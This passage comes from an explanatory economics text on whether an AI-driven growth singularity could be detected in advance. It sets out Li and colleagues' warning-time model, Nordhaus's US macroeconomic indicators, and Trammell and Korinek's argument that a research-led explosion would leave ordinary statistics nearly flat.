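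In their illustration, capability starts out growing at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, and a tenfold rise in capability makes ideas arrive about two and a half times as often. Without randomness, capability would become infinite after 16.65 months. With randomness, whether a blow-up happens still depends only on whether the returns to research, r, exceed 1, but the single date becomes a range, which is wider if progress comes in bigger steps.

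Li and colleagues then give an observer every advantage. The observer sees each idea arrive from the start, knows the initial pace, and knows how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The only question is whether progress is accelerating or steady, and the observer may be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. All times in the table are in months:

| Each idea raises capability by | Average blow-up date (90% range) | Ideas needed to decide | Average date of decision | Time left (90% range) |
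|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 (15.5–17.9) | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 17.0 (13.4–21.0) | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4–6.9 |
| 100% | 19.0 (9.7–31.9) | 9 | 17.3 | 0.9–2.8 |
| 900% | 25.2 (6.9–57.0) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.1–0.6 |

If progress consists of many small ideas, an observer can detect acceleration with most of the time before the singularity still left, but if it consists of a few big ones, detection comes almost at the end. When each idea speeds up the arrival of the next by a small proportion ℓ, the observer needs about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) ideas, and the time this takes is roughly proportional to the cube root of ℓ. For example, if ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many ideas, but they arrive about eight times as often, so detection takes about half as long.

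Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because no data directly measure the size of an idea. Even counting ideas is difficult. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three a day later. It is unclear how many of the rest would count as ideas that improve AI. A real observer would also have to estimate the initial pace, which would probably raise the number of ideas needed by about 59 per cent. If the size of the acceleration is unknown too, no fixed number of ideas guarantees a reliable answer, because a slight enough acceleration looks like steady progress.

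Detecting acceleration would not establish a type II path either, because growth can accelerate without a blow-up. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay before an idea comes into use prevents the blow-up, which agrees with Ord's result on generation times. With a three-month delay, growth is still faster than exponential, and the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

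Telling the two types apart would take more data, assuming the type I path has the same initial pace and acceleration. In a rough extension of their calculation with 1 per cent ideas, the observer would need about 300 ideas instead of 130, and would have about 5 months left instead of 10.

Even when a blow-up is known to be coming, its date is uncertain. If each idea doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples stay the same however close the blow-up is. If a response takes a year to prepare and must be ready in time with 95 per cent probability, preparation has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, it is 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting immediately would not give a 95 per cent chance of being ready.

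These results treat r as known. Li and colleagues also let r vary, with a 90 per cent range from 0.73 to 2.09. Among the cases that blow up, half do so within 17.3 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. The average wait in these cases is infinite, because values of r just above 1 delay the blow-up enormously. They stress that these numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

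### Nordhaus's indicators

Economists have to work with national statistics instead of a log of ideas. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asks what those statistics should look like if information technology were about to set off explosive growth, which he defines as growth above 20 per cent a year. In his model, computers and software improve rapidly and substitute for labour with an elasticity above 1. In one simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, technology improves capital by 10 per cent a year, and growth rises past the top of the chart after about 70 years.

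The model implies several changes along the way, which Nordhaus looks for in US data running to between 2012 and 2015:

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | above 1 | close to 1; ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | rising | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | rising | up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
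| Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising | rising slowly |
| Productivity outside information technology | rising fast, if official figures miss gains inside it | no broad rise |

Only the two rising shares point towards a singularity. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent rate of increase, the US would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. In the version published in 2021, he calls this conclusion tentative but says the tests can give early warning.

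Nordhaus also considers whether consumers might speed up growth by shifting their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. In US data since 1929, goods with rapidly falling prices have instead tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusions, citing work in progress by one of them. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also show little sign of an explosion driven by machines that build machines.

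The official 2026 figures from earlier fit the same picture. Output per hour is growing at its long-run average of 2.1 per cent a year, which is an inverse growth rate of about 48 years. Labour's latest share, about 52.4 per cent, leaves 47.6 per cent for capital in Nordhaus's broad sense of all other income. At 0.47 points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, capital's share would reach 80 per cent around 2095. (A straight-line projection is a weak guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate.)

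These tests are much better at detecting type I explosions than type II. In Nordhaus's model, which follows a type I path, technology improves at a constant rate and growth accelerates because machines replace labour in production. The half-automated economy has a type II singularity, yet it would fail three of the tests all the way to T because its elasticity is exactly 1, capital's share stays at one half, and capital falls relative to output. Only the productivity growth test would detect it.

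### If the explosion starts in research

Nordhaus expects capital's takeover of income to "flash warning signals" well in advance. Trammell and Korinek argue that a singularity that begins in research could arrive with almost no transition, and that ordinary economic statistics would give very little warning.

The main reason is that AI research can speed up enormously while output barely rises, as in the earlier three-loop example. A sector that makes up 2 per cent of GDP, slightly more than the US spends on information-processing equipment, would add only 1 percentage point to GDP growth if it grew by 50 per cent a year. In the noise example, growth typically varied by more than that from year to year.

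This makes the hypothesis harder to test. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to an explosion within two decades. If they expect it to build up through production, with only a 30 per cent chance of leaving today's statistics flat, flat statistics should lower their estimate to 7 per cent. If they expect it to start in research, with a 95 per cent chance of flat statistics, their estimate should fall only to 19 per cent. Flat GDP growth is therefore poor evidence against a research-led singularity, but advocates can't count it in favour of one, because flat growth is at least as likely if no singularity is coming.

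The evidence has to come from research itself. Trammell and Korinek cite a finding by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues that capital's share of AI research spending is rising at an accelerating pace, as expected if machines were taking over research tasks. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues caution that such a figure doesn't measure effective research effort or the returns to it, partly because the company's computing power was growing at the same time.

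A forecast can still be tested before the explosion if it names a date and a measure of research progress. If it names neither, no data from that period could refute it. Trammell and Korinek mention models in which machines do nearly all research and development within several years. If people still do much of the research after that time, those forecasts will have failed, whatever has happened to GDP.
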